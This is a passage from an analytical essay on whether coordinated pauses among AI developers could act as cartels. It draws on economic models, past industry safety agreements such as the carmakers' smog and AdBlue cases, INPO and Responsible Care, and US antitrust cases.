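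The table applies their formulas to mid-range values. The products are partial substitutes (γ = 0.5, where 1 means identical), the cost of investing is r = 2, and A, which measures demand above production cost, is 100.

| What the companies decide together | Sustainability of each product | Output of each company |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27 | 51 |
| Sustainability only | 19 | 48 |
| Output only | 33 | 44 |
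| Both | 20 | 40 |

Companies invest least in sustainability when it is the only thing they coordinate on. A company with a greener product takes customers from its rival, and it ignores the rival's loss when it decides alone. When the two decide together, they take that loss into account, so both invest less. In this example, each company's profit rises by about 3% and customers' benefit falls by about 12%.

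When companies coordinate on output, they can't compete on quantity, so they compete harder on sustainability and invest more in it. Customers still lose from getting less of the product, and they gain overall only if the products are close substitutes and sustainability is fairly cheap.

Requiring that customers end up no worse off doesn't help much, because companies that coordinate on sustainability would then have to invest as much as they would have separately, and their agreement would achieve nothing. *Production Agreements, Sustainability Investments, and Consumer Welfare*, by Schinkel, Spiegel and Treuren, extends the main results to investments that also change the cost of producing each unit. These findings are awkward for competition authorities, which have been more willing to let companies coordinate on sustainability than on prices or output.

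How well the result applies to AI depends on the kind of safety. A hospital will pay more for a model that doesn't leak its records, so a developer that offers one takes business from its rivals. If developers agreed on a common level of that kind of safety, they might well choose a lower one than competition would have produced. But few people choose a chatbot because it is less likely to help a stranger make a biological weapon. Competition produces little of that kind of safety, so an agreement has less to reduce.

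Schinkel and Spiegel found an exception to their main result. One company's investment may also raise demand for its rival's product, perhaps because the whole industry's reputation improves. If this spillover is large enough (more than 0.25 in their example, on a scale from 0 to 1), companies that coordinate invest more than companies that don't. Preventing a catastrophe protects every developer's business, so it looks more like this exception than like the main result.

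Schinkel and Spiegel left out of their analysis people who care about sustainability but don't buy the product, such as vegetarians who care about chickens. They argue that including these people would strengthen their case, because companies that coordinate still invest the least unless spillovers are large. By the same logic, developers have no reason to choose more safety together than they would apart unless the hazard threatens them as well as the public, or the law makes them pay for the harm.

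A pacing agreement raises a more direct problem because it limits capability. Customers pay for capability, and a more capable AI system takes business from rivals, so capability plays the same role as sustainability does in the economic model. If we replace "sustainability" with "capability" in the table, the second row describes a pacing agreement between companies that face no hazard. They invest less and earn more, and their customers are worse off. If the companies are racing towards disaster, the agreement is meant to produce that same fall in investment.

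### What an outsider could observe

Based on the models, four signs seem worth watching. The more often an honest slowdown would also show one of them, the less that sign should change an observer's mind.

| | If the slowdown protects the public | If it mainly protects its members |
|---|---|---|
| After the hazard is fixed | Limits ease | Limits stay in place |
| Resources saved | Mostly go to safety work | Mostly go to profits or sales |
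| Price of existing models | Steady or falling | Members' prices rise together |
| Outsiders behind the frontier | Can catch up as far as the safety limit | Face barriers long before they are dangerous |

Once someone fixes the flaw in the worked example, the public no longer gains from the limits, but the developers still gain 6 and so have a reason to keep the limits in place. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader waits only until safety or its rival catches up. An agreement that works this way would have a release condition, a measurable safety finding that ends the restriction, and would tighten the limits if tests found something worse. One extension proves little, since experts can disagree about whether a fix works, but several extensions without new test results would be much harder to justify. Ending the limits early doesn't prove good faith, because members may drop them when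 an outsider is about to overtake them.

Delay is useful only if developers learn something about safety in the meantime. If the two developers in the example each spent 2 of the 3 they saved on safety research, their joint gain would fall from 6 to 2, and the agreement would look much less like a way to make money. The computing freed by Gan's common rule goes to customers instead, because Gan keeps safety's share fixed at 5%. Customers may like that, but it adds no safety research. An observer also has to check the accounting, since a developer could relabel its ordinary product testing as safety research.

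A danger in unreleased models does not justify charging more for models already on sale. If anything, developers can use computing they no longer need for training to serve more customers, which should push prices down. Prices should be compared for the same model over time, because quality-adjusted prices would fall more slowly even in an honest pause, as quality improved more slowly. A chip shortage could also raise prices, but it should raise outsiders' prices too. If only the members' prices rise, the members may have started coordinating on sales as well, and in Schinkel and Spiegel's example customers do worst when companies coordinate on both.

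In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger comes from the most capable system, so the company behind can keep racing while the leader waits. A slowdown aimed at that danger can leave weaker developers alone until they get near the safety limit. Restrictions on entry at the frontier are harder to interpret, because in several of the race models even honest members have a reason to want fewer rivals there. Schinkel (2023), in a presentation on environmental agreements, asked what "less restrictive means" an authority should consider. For AI, one would be to hold a newcomer to the same safety limit as the members instead of keeping it out. Rejecting this milder option without a safety reason would count against the members, as it would with amendments to a safety law.

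## What happened when other industries coordinated in the name of safety or the environment?

Carmakers, nuclear power companies and chemical manufacturers have all cooperated on safety and pollution. In some cases, documents later became public or researchers measured the results, so we can ask what an outsider might have noticed at the time. US prosecutors accused American carmakers of using their cooperation to hold back cleaner technology, and German carmakers admitted to something similar. Nuclear operators and chemical companies tried to police themselves, with very different results. Two other accusations, one about a deal between carmakers and California and one about investors' climate alliances, drew objections from the start.

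### American carmakers and smog

Scientists found in the early 1950s that car exhaust was a major cause of smog. On July 1, 1955, the main American carmakers signed a cross-licensing agreement that let each use the others' patents on pollution controls. They also agreed to share technical data through their trade association, the Automobile Manufacturers Association. Judge Real, who heard later lawsuits, explained in *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1973) that no company could publish its development data or offer a finished device to the public unless the others agreed.

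Fifteen states alleged further terms of the carmakers' agreement in the State of Washington's *Motion for Leave to File Complaint and Complaint* (1970). They said the carmakers jointly valued outside inventors' patents, and that if one carmaker got a licence from an outsider, the others had to get terms as good. They also claimed that the carmakers would install pollution controls only on an agreed date, and had tried at least three times to postpone it.

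The carmakers said they were fighting smog, and the federal government had encouraged them to work together. TIME's *Autos*, a report on the Justice Department's 1969 lawsuit, describes the device at the centre of the case, which fed unburned gasoline from the crankcase back into the engine and cost the buyer $5 to $10. General Motors had developed it, and every carmaker could use it for free. The department claimed that the companies could have fitted it to all their 1962 models but agreed to wait until 1963.

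Carmakers might have wanted to wait because few buyers will pay extra for a device that cleans everybody's air, since they get very little of the benefit themselves. And once one company shows that a device works, regulators can demand it from all of them. The states alleged that the carmakers agreed in late 1962 to delay an improved version that California had signalled it would make compulsory. If so, the rule against announcing a device without the others' consent protected the carmakers from any member that was willing to go first.

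The people breathing the air lost most. Outside suppliers may have lost too, though this part of the case is weak. TIME names two, W. R. Grace and American Machine & Foundry, whose exhaust controls the carmakers rejected in favour of their own. If the carmakers did value patents jointly, an inventor was in effect dealing with a single buyer. But the states and cities that sued conceded that the carmakers had not conspired to stop anyone else from making or selling pollution controls.

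Most of what outsiders know about the agreement came from a federal grand jury, which gathered evidence for 18 months and ended without an indictment. The Justice Department filed a civil suit in January 1969 and settled it that October. The carmakers refused to settle if they had to admit liability, so the settlement included no admission, according to *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 1970). *Conspiracy polluters* (Mother Jones, 2000) reports that the grand jury's foreman was furious and told a newspaper that there was much more to the case than the settlement suggested, but that he could go to jail for explaining. In May 1971, Congressman Phil Burton released a secret Justice Department memo on the case, according to Care for Crash Victims' document list, *1970s polution control efforts*.

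States and cities then sued to make the carmakers pay for fitting pollution controls to cars already on the road. Judge Real assumed for the sake of argument that the companies had agreed to delay known devices, but he dismissed the suits because he thought antitrust law was meant to protect competition and could not be used to clean the air. In 1976 an appeals court dismissed the claims of 22 states and other plaintiffs, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1976). The carmakers' agreement on data and publicity is therefore well documented, but no trial tested the allegation that they deliberately delayed the devices.

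Real made clear that the cross-licence was not illegal in itself, and sharing patents can get a good device into more cars sooner. The ban on solo announcements and the alleged common installation date are harder to explain, because engineers can do joint research without either. The settlement made about the same distinction. Its later version, the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982), bars the carmakers from agreeing to delay installation or to withhold individual statements from regulators, but leaves them free to do lawful joint research.

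That version also requires a carmaker to tell the Justice Department whenever it agrees to any of four kinds of clause with another manufacturer, though reporting a clause does not make it legal. The four are licences covering future patents, limits on publicity, joint valuation of outsiders' patents, and demands for terms as good as anyone else's.

An outsider in the 1960s would not have known about the consent rule, so the outside suppliers were a better clue. The Justice Department said that car executives had called it "technologically impossible" to put new exhaust controls on all 1966 models, and that the carmakers then did so because outside firms had developed similar devices. When an industry says something can't be done and a small supplier is already doing it, the agreement deserves a closer look. The AI equivalent would be a group of leading developers insisting that a safeguard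 is impractical while a smaller company ships it.

### German carmakers and the small tank

Diesel cars can remove nitrogen oxides from their exhaust by spraying it with a urea solution called AdBlue. Using more AdBlue can clean the exhaust better but requires a bigger tank or more refills. According to a European Commission summary (2021), Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group agreed on June 25, 2009 to use small tanks in Europe that would last 10,000 km between refills. They also told each other how much AdBlue they expected their cars to use. JURIST's *European Commission imposes €875 million fine on BMW, Volkswagen for emissions technology* (2021) reports that the companies held frequent technical meetings and colluded until October 2014.

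The carmakers said they wanted to make refilling convenient for customers, according to CarExpert's *BMW, Volkswagen fined by the EU for collusion*, and that may well have been one reason. But through the agreement, each company also learned whether the others would clean their exhaust more than the law required, which competitors should have to guess. DieselNet reports that the Commission objected to the companies removing that uncertainty. Each could fit a small tank without worrying that another would start advertising a much cleaner diesel.

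Buyers lost the chance to choose that cleaner car, as the EU's competition chief, Margrethe Vestager, pointed out in DW's *EU fines German carmakers over alleged cartel activities* (2021). The carmakers colluded without excluding rivals, so a carmaker outside the group lost nothing and could have gained by selling a cleaner diesel itself. The result fits Schinkel and Spiegel's model, in which companies that coordinate only on a product's environmental quality tend to provide less of it.

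Daimler reported the cartel to the Commission and, because it confessed first, paid no fine. The case began in 2017 and ended in July 2021, when the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million. Volkswagen's fine was reduced by 45% for cooperating, according to Ashurst, and the Commission reduced every fine by 20% because it had never before punished a cartel purely for holding back technical development. All three companies acknowledged their part and settled.

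The carmakers also claimed that they never carried out the agreement. This made no difference under EU law because the Commission treated the agreement as illegal by its nature, as Wolters Kluwer's *Uncharted legal territory* explains. But the claim matters to anyone using the case as evidence about pollution, because the decision establishes that the companies agreed to limit themselves, not that their cars were dirtier as a result.

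For AI, the most useful part of this case is the cooperation that the Commission accepted. The companies had also standardized the filler neck for AdBlue tanks, discussed quality standards for the fluid and jointly developed software for dosing it. Reed Smith's *EC imposes 875 million cartel fine on car manufacturers for jeopardising* (2021) says that the Commission did not object to any of these. The Commission also investigated the companies' cooperation on filters for petrol cars and did not find enough evidence of a violation.

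One authority reviewed the same companies' cooperation on the same technology and found some parts legal and others illegal. A standard filler neck lets any pump fit any car, and each company can still clean its exhaust as thoroughly as it likes. The agreement on tanks limited how thoroughly the companies would clean it, whereas a safety standard normally sets a minimum that members are free to exceed.

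A shared format for reporting dangerous test results is much like the filler neck. An agreement among AI developers on how much testing each will do is like the tank, unless members are free to do more. A pacing agreement limits capability, so an observer should check that it doesn't also limit caution, for example by preventing a member from stopping earlier than the others or publishing a warning without asking them.

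In the German case, outsiders could see the tank but couldn't have learned much from its size. Three rivals offering the same range without a law requiring it might have looked odd, but each might have worked out separately how often drivers were willing to refill.

### Nuclear operators and chemical companies

American nuclear utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. They agreed to common standards for running their plants and let INPO assess how well each plant met them. Their stated reason was to prevent another accident. They also had a commercial reason, because an accident at one company's plant could turn the public against all of them.

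The utilities gained protection from one another's mistakes. It's hard to find anyone they shut out, and government regulation had already left them little competition to restrict. The political scientist Joseph Rees studied the institute and concluded that it had greatly reduced the risk of accidents. King and Lenox report his conclusion in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* but don't test it.

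By the time King and Lenox wrote, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) had twice given its assessment of a member's plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator. The commission then did its own inspections and in one case ordered a shutdown. A cartel has little reason to give the government evidence that could close a member's plant. But INPO chose when to share its assessments, and outsiders couldn't know how many bad ones it withheld.

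Chemical companies also faced shared blame. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Over the 1980s the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%, and most people didn't distinguish between chemical companies. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association created Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. Its six codes contain more than 100 management practices, from planning for emergencies to preventing pollution.

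The codes required companies to take certain actions but set no targets for results. A member had to work on reducing waste, for example, but chose its own goal, and King and Lenox point out that a programme to use less office paper could count. Companies graded themselves once a year and sent the results to the association, signed by the chief executive, but nobody had to check them. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association's policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the code, but it had never expelled one for failing to comply.

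Members gained a better reputation and some protection after an accident, because they could say they had followed the industry's code. The code didn't exclude any company, but it risked making careless companies look careful.

King and Lenox checked this using the reports of toxic chemical releases that the US government had required from factories since 1987. They followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They gave more weight to more toxic chemicals, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much pollution to expect from a plant of a given size and line of business, and scored each plant by how far it was above or below that.

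Dirtier companies and companies in dirtier lines of business were more likely to belong to Responsible Care. Belonging didn't seem to make them cleaner. After 1990, the rate at which non-members cut their emissions rose by about 11 percentage points a year, while the rate for members rose by about 2. When King and Lenox compared individual plants, the gap was smaller, about 13 points for non-members and 6 for members.

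The evidence that Responsible Care harmed its members' performance is weaker than it looks. When each company was compared with itself over time, members still improved more slowly relative to their industry, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. That comparison draws only on the few companies that joined or left during the period. The study's models also explained very little of the variation between companies, and members may have looked dirty in 1990 partly because they reported their emissions more carefully. The safest conclusion is that Responsible Care showed no sign of helping its members improve in its first six years. Total toxic emissions still fell by nearly half over the period. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports that Lenox credited the drop mainly to public pressure and more efficient production.

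To explain why INPO did better, King and Lenox point to its smaller number of companies, the lack of competition between them and the presence of a regulator. They suggest that self-regulation may need penalties imposed by "informed outsiders", meaning people who don't work for the industry but can see how each company performs.

Responsible Care had such weak penalties partly because antitrust law often restricts how far competitors can go in punishing one another for breaking a joint agreement. Customers need that protection from trade associations, but it can leave an honest safety programme unable to enforce its rules. INPO avoided this problem because the government held the power to punish. AI developers who want an enforceable agreement may likewise have to choose between weak penalties and outside enforcement. A developer who proposes letting an outside authority impose the penalties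 looks more trustworthy than one who wants the members to impose them.

Outsiders could have seen the warning signs about Responsible Care: its rules set no targets and required no outside checks, and the association never used its power to expel members. These are signs of a weak programme more than of a cartel. A weak agreement can still mislead the public if it leads a government to believe that regulation is unnecessary.

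The programme did change. By 2002 an industry representative was citing new management rules and a compulsory security programme with outside verification, and the trade writer Basta later described its mandatory compliance and audits as remarkable. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King says that a federal report credited his research with Lenox for helping the programme live up to its promise. They could do that research only because the law made every plant publish its emissions. AI developers face no equivalent requirement, so researchers would struggle to do a similar study of a safety agreement between them.

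### California's car deal and the climate alliances

In July 2019 Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen announced a deal with California to keep cutting the emissions of their new cars every year, while the federal government was preparing to loosen its own standards. The companies said they wanted cleaner cars and rules they could plan around, and the deal gave them such rules. Car buyers might have paid more, but the deal didn't shut other carmakers out, and Volvo later joined.

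Within weeks the Justice Department opened an antitrust inquiry into whether the four had illegally agreed with one another. The department publicly defended the inquiry, but Law360's *DOJ Defends Emissions Deal Probe, But Is It Blowing Smoke?* reported that its reasons satisfied neither congressional Democrats nor competition lawyers. It closed the inquiry in February 2020 without taking action. That June one of its lawyers, John Elias, told Congress that the department's leaders had ordered the inquiry the day after the president attacked the deal on Twitter. They denied a political motive.

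Closing an inquiry doesn't prove that a deal was legal, and it was reasonable to ask whether the carmakers had dealt separately with California or first made a pact among themselves. But the visible signs were mostly good. The companies announced the deal themselves, made it with a government, and committed to more pollution control. The case also shows that accusations of collusion can be politically motivated, so a government investigation of a safety agreement is weak evidence against it.

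The dispute over investors' climate alliances is harder to judge. In November 2024 Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, three investment companies that own large stakes in many of the same coal producers. The states allege that the three used their shares and climate commitments to push the producers to mine less coal, and that this raised electricity prices. The companies deny colluding. The alliances said they existed because climate change threatens the value of investments.

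If the states are right, the investors gained from higher coal prices at the expense of electricity customers. A coal producer without these shareholders would have gained too, because it could sell more at the higher price. The alliances had published their pledges, so the dispute is mostly about what investors did with those pledges in private.

In August 2025 a federal judge in Texas let most of the claims go ahead. At that stage a judge assumes that the allegations are true, so the ruling is little guide to the strength of the evidence. The asset managers' alliance had already suspended its work, soon after BlackRock left, and the banks' alliance shut down in October 2025. Members had been leaving for some time under legal and political pressure. An antitrust accusation can therefore help to end a cooperative effort before any court decides whether it was a cartel.

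Among these cases, the coal lawsuit is the closest to a pacing agreement. The carmakers were accused of agreeing to hold back equipment that made their product safer, which was bad for both competition and the air. If investors did get companies to mine less coal, they limited the harmful product itself, so customers paid more but the air got cleaner. A joint pause in AI development would involve the same kind of tradeoff, so a court could rightly condemn the carmakers and still find the pause harder to judge.

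Some of the evidence that would help with coal would also help with AI, such as whether producers owned by the alliances' members cut output more than other producers did. Price is a less useful clue for coal than for AI models already on sale, because cutting coal output raises the price whatever the investors' motive.

### The signs that recur

| Case | What the agreement limited | Outsider with power over members | How the facts came out |
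|---|---|---|---|
| American carmakers | Announcements of new devices and, allegedly, when to install them | None in the agreement | Grand jury, lawsuits and a leaked memo |
| German carmakers | How far to clean exhaust beyond the law | None in the agreement | Daimler confessed |
| INPO | Unsafe operation of plants | Federal nuclear regulator | A scholar's study |
| Responsible Care | Very little, since members set their own targets | None at first | Public emissions data |
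| California deal | Emissions from new cars | State of California | The companies announced it |
| Climate alliances | Coal output, allegedly | None in the alliances | Published pledges, then a lawsuit |

The clearest warning sign in the two carmaker cases is a limit on how much a member may do for safety. Honest cooperation rarely needs such a limit, though companies might reasonably agree not to publish a safety method that would also help attackers. They should be able to explain each exception.

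Control over what members can say is also suspicious, and it appears most clearly in the American case. It is very harmful because it hides evidence of the group's other suspicious conduct. The German carmakers shared private forecasts with each other, which is different from promising to keep quiet, but their customers were also left uninformed.

The most reassuring sign is an outsider who can punish members and whom they can't overrule. INPO and the California deal had one. Responsible Care did not, and its results were disappointing, though nobody showed that it was a cartel. So an outsider's power is better evidence that an agreement will work than that its members are honest.

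Published terms helped in California but settled little in the coal dispute. The secret agreements stayed secret for years. The Justice Department sued 14 years after the American carmakers signed theirs, and the Commission opened its case 8 years after the German companies agreed on the tanks. In both cases the decisive information came from legal compulsion or a confession. If an observer sees nothing wrong with an AI safety agreement in its first year, that is only weak evidence that the agreement is harmless.

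We can't tell from these cases how often the signs would be wrong. Both groups of carmakers limited what their members could do, but if only half of all cartels did that, two cartels picked at random would both do it a quarter of the time. These cases also weren't picked at random. They are famous because somebody confessed, sued or collected the data. The table can't include cartels that nobody exposed or the many honest agreements that no prosecutor looked at, some of which may contain the same suspicious clauses. To work out an error rate, a researcher would need a full list of safety agreements in some industry, including the ones that never made the news, and a reliable way to find out what each of them did.

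## Where does antitrust law draw the line today?

No American court has ruled on a joint pause in AI development, so lawyers have to reason from cases about engineers' fees, college football, office supplies and electrical conduit. A case under Section 1 of the Sherman Act has up to three stages. First, the plaintiff must prove that competitors made an agreement. The court then chooses between the per se rule and the rule of reason. If it chooses the rule of reason, the two sides take turns proving harm and benefit. Suppose that four leading developers stop training new models in the same month, and their customers sue.

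### Proving an agreement

The customers can't win just by showing that all four stopped at once. Each developer may have reacted to the same alarming incident, or seen a rival stop and decided it could stop too. Felstead cites *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly*, a 2007 Supreme Court decision about telephone companies, for the point that companies in a small market can follow each other's moves without breaking Section 1. The customers need what lawyers call a plus factor, which is evidence beyond parallel behaviour that points to an agreement, such as messages in which the developers settled on a date to stop.

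The agreement doesn't have to be written. In criminal cases over prices, bids or markets, the agreement itself is the offence, and prosecutors need not show that anyone acted on it, according to a Justice Department manual that Felstead quotes. By the same logic, developers who signed an agreement to pause and then ignored it could still have broken the law, though customers would struggle to show any loss.

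OpenAI's charter shows how easily a company's own decision can become an agreement. OpenAI promised in the charter to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence first. If OpenAI only stopped competing, it would be acting alone and Section 1 wouldn't apply. But it can't assist a competitor unless the competitor accepts its help, and the charter leaves the details to "case-by-case agreements". Felstead thinks such a deal might count as an illegal restriction of output, but also that the promise is so vague it may never take effect.

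### Choosing the test

Courts condemn output limits under the per se rule when the limits are "naked", meaning their only purpose is to restrict competition. They are more lenient when a limit is "ancillary", meaning it helps a legitimate deal work. In the classic example, an English case from 1711, the seller of a bakery promised not to compete with the buyer in the same area for a limited time. The promise reduced competition, but without it few people would have paid much for the bakery.

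If two developers build a model together to test safeguards and agree not to release it until the tests are finished, that restriction is ancillary to their joint project. It's much harder to say what project the restriction serves when they agree to hold back models that each has built separately.

The Supreme Court's *Ohio v. American Express* (2018) sets out the order of proof under the rule of reason. The customers must first show that the pause substantially harmed competition, for example by raising prices or keeping better models off the market. The developers must then show that the pause also benefited competition. If they do, the customers can still win by showing that a milder restriction would have achieved the same benefit. If anyone with a basic grasp of economics could see the harm, courts can take a "quick look", which skips the detailed study of the market and goes straight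 to the developers' justification.

A safety pause is hard to defend once the developers have to show a benefit, because only benefits to competition count. In the earlier example of a real hazard and a small loss from delay, the public avoided 8 in expected harm and lost 3 by waiting. A court that strictly followed the Supreme Court's 1978 decision on engineers would count the loss but not the avoided harm.

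### Safety as a defence

The National Society of Professional Engineers had 69,000 members, about 12,000 of whom worked as consultants on projects such as bridges and factories. Its code of ethics barred members from quoting a price until the client had chosen an engineer on reputation. If a client insisted on comparing prices, the engineer was supposed to withdraw. The government sued in 1972. The society admitted the essential facts but argued that bidding on price would lead to cheap, careless work that endangered the public.

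In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the defence that price competition leads to dangerous engineering, without deciding whether that was true. The trial court had made no finding on whether price competition had ever had that effect, and the justices thought none was needed.

The Supreme Court rejected the engineers' safety argument for their ban on competitive bidding partly because the argument confirmed the charge. The ban could make engineers more careful only if it kept their fees up, which was what the government was complaining about. A pacing agreement has the same problem, because it makes the world safer only if it holds back more capable models, and that is the harm customers would allege.

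The justices also thought exemptions should come from Congress. The Sherman Act is based on the view that competition produces better goods as well as cheaper ones, and the justices thought this included safer ones. Cars, drugs, food and aircraft parts can all hurt people, so an exception for dangerous products would amount to repealing the statute. An industry that thinks competition is bad for it can ask Congress for an exemption, as farm cooperatives and insurers had done successfully.

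Felstead sees some merit in the argument that frontier AI is different in kind. The possible harm is catastrophic and would mostly fall on people who never bought anything from the developers, so a court might treat a monitored pause more leniently. But the engineers' case is more similar than this suggests, because a collapsing bridge also kills people who never hired the engineer, and the justices mentioned harm to "the public at large". The real difference is the size of the possible disaster. The 1978 opinion has no exception for size, so a judge who made one would be changing the rule.

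The decision still let an engineer refuse to discuss price until he understood the job, as long as he made that choice himself. In a footnote, the Supreme Court noted that courts had upheld limits on how companies market a product when the limits protected people and didn't harm competition. The society could also ask the trial court to approve a narrower rule against deceptively low bids. For AI developers, this suggests that a shared rule against releasing models with one specific, unfixed flaw would be easier to defend than a limit on how fast they all work.

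### Limits on output

The National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA), which regulates American college sports, began to restrict televised football in 1951 because it thought broadcasts were keeping people away from stadiums. The University of Pennsylvania announced that it would televise all its home games anyway. It gave in after the NCAA declared it a member in bad standing and the four colleges due to play there that season refused to come.

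Thirty years later the association still allowed each college only six television appearances every two years. The network NBC offered a better deal to a group of colleges with big football programmes, and the association threatened any college that accepted with penalties in football and other sports. Two universities sued. The trial judge called the association a "classic cartel" because it set production limits and punished members who broke them.

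In *NCAA v. Board of Regents of Univ. of Okla.* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court said that output limits are normally illegal per se. But it judged the NCAA's limits on televised football under the rule of reason, because colleges can't offer football at all unless they agree on some rules, such as the size of the field and the number of players. The NCAA still lost. Many more games would have been on television without its plan, and the plan didn't protect ticket sales, since it allowed broadcasts at all the hours when colleges were playing.

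The opinion rules out two other defences that AI developers might try. Good motives don't excuse an agreement that harms competition. Parties to a naked output limit also can't defend it by arguing that nobody has proved they have market power, so free, downloadable models made by outsiders might not help the four developers much.

Developers might do better by claiming the football exception. They could argue that common limits keep frontier AI available at all, because one careless release could cause a disaster that ended the whole business. But developers already sell frontier models without any such agreement, whereas colleges have to cooperate to play a football match. The argument also depends on persuading a judge that the disaster is likely, which would require the kind of evidence that the judges in the engineers' case thought irrelevant.

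Felstead's longer paper mentions another way around the per se rule, which is that judges may hesitate to apply it to kinds of arrangements they have little experience with. The football opinion offers little support for this. In a footnote, the Supreme Court agreed that inexperience is a reason for care, but said price and output limits between competitors are generally dangerous enough to condemn without studying the industry.

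Meese (2021) criticizes the exception. He objects that the justices spared the association from the per se rule because it needed other rules, which nobody had challenged, and named no possible benefit of the television limits themselves. As a result, he argues, every restriction a sports league adopts gets the more lenient test, however harmful it looks. If courts treated an AI safety body the same way, its members could avoid automatic condemnation of a harmful output limit by adding it to a useful set of testing rules.

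### Shutting out competitors

The engineers and the colleges restricted competition among themselves. Courts treat exclusion differently, and a case about office supplies set the main limit on the per se rule. About 100 retailers in the Pacific Northwest bought their stock through a cooperative, Northwest Wholesale Stationers, which shared its profits with them as rebates. In 1978 they expelled a member, Pacific Stationery, without a hearing or an explanation. Pacific later said they were punishing it for running its own wholesale business, while the cooperative said Pacific had failed to report a change of ownership.

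The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985) that a cooperative's expulsion of Pacific, a member, was not illegal per se. For the per se rule to apply, Pacific had to show that the cooperative had market power or controlled something competitors couldn't do without. It had shown neither, and it could still buy supplies from the cooperative at the same list prices as members, though without the rebate. The lack of a hearing didn't make the expulsion illegal, just as a hearing would not have made an illegal boycott legal. But if the cooperative's stated reason was a pretext, a court could consider that under the rule of reason.

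A few start-ups that pooled their test data could therefore expel a member with little legal risk. Four leading developers that did the same would face more risk, especially if large customers refused to buy any model without the group's safety certificate. The justices listed earlier boycotts that the Court had condemned outright, including one that denied a product a certification it needed.

A fight over electrical wiring shows how companies can misuse a safety standard. The National Fire Protection Association, a private body whose members include companies, insurers, academics and firefighters, publishes a model electrical code that many state and local governments adopt as law. Carlon, which made plastic conduit (the tubing that protects wires), proposed that the code allow its product. Allied Tube, which made steel conduit, and other steel companies defeated the proposal by recruiting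 people to join the association and vote against it.

Carlon's parent company sued, and a jury found Allied liable. The trial judge set the verdict aside because he thought the law on lobbying protected Allied. An appeals court restored the jury's award in *Indian Head Inc v. Allied Tube & Conduit Corporation*, and the Supreme Court upheld that decision, seven to two, in *Allied Tube Conduit Corporation v. Indian Head, Inc* (1988).

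### Lobbying together

The protection that Allied claimed comes from two Supreme Court cases of the 1960s, *Noerr* and *Pennington*. Competitors may jointly ask the government for a law without violating antitrust law, even if the law they get hurts their rivals. So the four developers could together ask Congress to make every AI company pause, even if they privately hoped the law would ruin a newcomer.

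Antitrust law can reach rivals who privately agree to shut out a newcomer, but not rivals who persuade a legislature to do it. It would not have reached the bootleggers in Yandle's account, who supported bans on Sunday liquor sales because the bans closed their legal competitors for the day. So the lack of an antitrust case over a rule that developers lobbied for doesn't show whether the rule is fair to newcomers.

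Allied lost its protection because it had tried to influence a private association. According to the Supreme Court, immunity covers restrictions that result from valid government action, and the fire association had no official authority, even though governments routinely copied its code. The *Brief of the United States and the Federal Trade Commission Amicus Curiae* had described the conduct as an agreement among commercial members to keep a competitor's product out of a standard. If leading developers took over a private testing body and voted down a safer method sold by a competitor, they couldn't defend themselves by pointing out that states often write the body's tests into law.

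Competitors also lose the protection for joint lobbying if they restrict trade to pressure the government. In the 1980s, lawyers in Washington who represented poor defendants stopped taking new cases until the city paid them more. In 1990 the Supreme Court treated their boycott as illegal price-fixing, even though they were seeking a new law. Developers could jointly ask Congress for a safety statute, but they would take a serious risk if they agreed to withhold their models until it passed one.

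### Coordinated pausing, version by version

Alaga and Schuett propose four versions of coordinated pausing, in which other companies halt similar work when one company's model fails a safety test. In every version, developers also stop publishing research related to the danger. This resembles the American carmakers' control over announcements, but it may be sensible if the research would help attackers.

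Felstead assesses the legal risk of each version in his longer paper. Under voluntary pausing, each developer decides for itself whether to stop, promises nothing, and faces pressure only from public opinion. Because there is no agreement, he sees little antitrust risk unless the developers have a secret understanding. The drawback is that any of them can start again whenever it likes.

With a mutual auditor, each developer hires the same outside auditor to test its models, instead of signing a contract with its competitors. Each promises to pause if one of its models fails or if the auditor reports that another developer's model has failed. Felstead thinks this is easier to defend than a direct agreement but still risky, because one company's failed test stops another company's work. An independent auditor would help, as would objective tests that leave nothing to discretion. With both,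 developers would have a respectable argument that courts should apply the rule of reason.

Separate contracts don't rule out an agreement among the signers, however. When Apple began selling e-books, it signed separate contracts with five publishers, and in 2015 an appeals court upheld a finding that it had organized a price-fixing conspiracy among them. An auditor with nothing to sell would look very different from Apple, but each developer that signed with it would know that the others had signed too, and probably wouldn't have signed otherwise.

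In a pausing agreement, the developers contract directly with one another to carry out the whole scheme. This version carries the most legal risk because the developers have promised each other in writing to produce less, and a court could hold it illegal per se.

In the fourth version, a law requires the pause. A company that obeys a statute isn't conspiring, so the antitrust problem largely disappears. In June 2026, Felstead thought Congress was unlikely to act soon.

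A pause required by law and a pause required by contract could delay the same models for the same number of months and harm customers equally, but only the contract would expose the developers to triple damages. The legal difference is who made the decision. The parties to a private agreement have little reason to weigh the interests of customers and newcomers, while a legislature can do so, although nothing guarantees that it will.

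### The evidence a working pause creates

Each of the terms that Felstead says a working pause needs would give a plaintiff something different.

| Term | Why a pause needs it | What it gives a plaintiff |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Nobody will stop for long if rivals are free to continue | The agreement itself, with its terms |
| Duty to notify | Developers can't respond to a danger they haven't heard about | A record of competitors discussing unreleased products |
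| Verification | One secret training run could win the race | Proof that the members policed each other's output |
| Penalties | A member can gain by breaking its promise | A resemblance to the college football plan |

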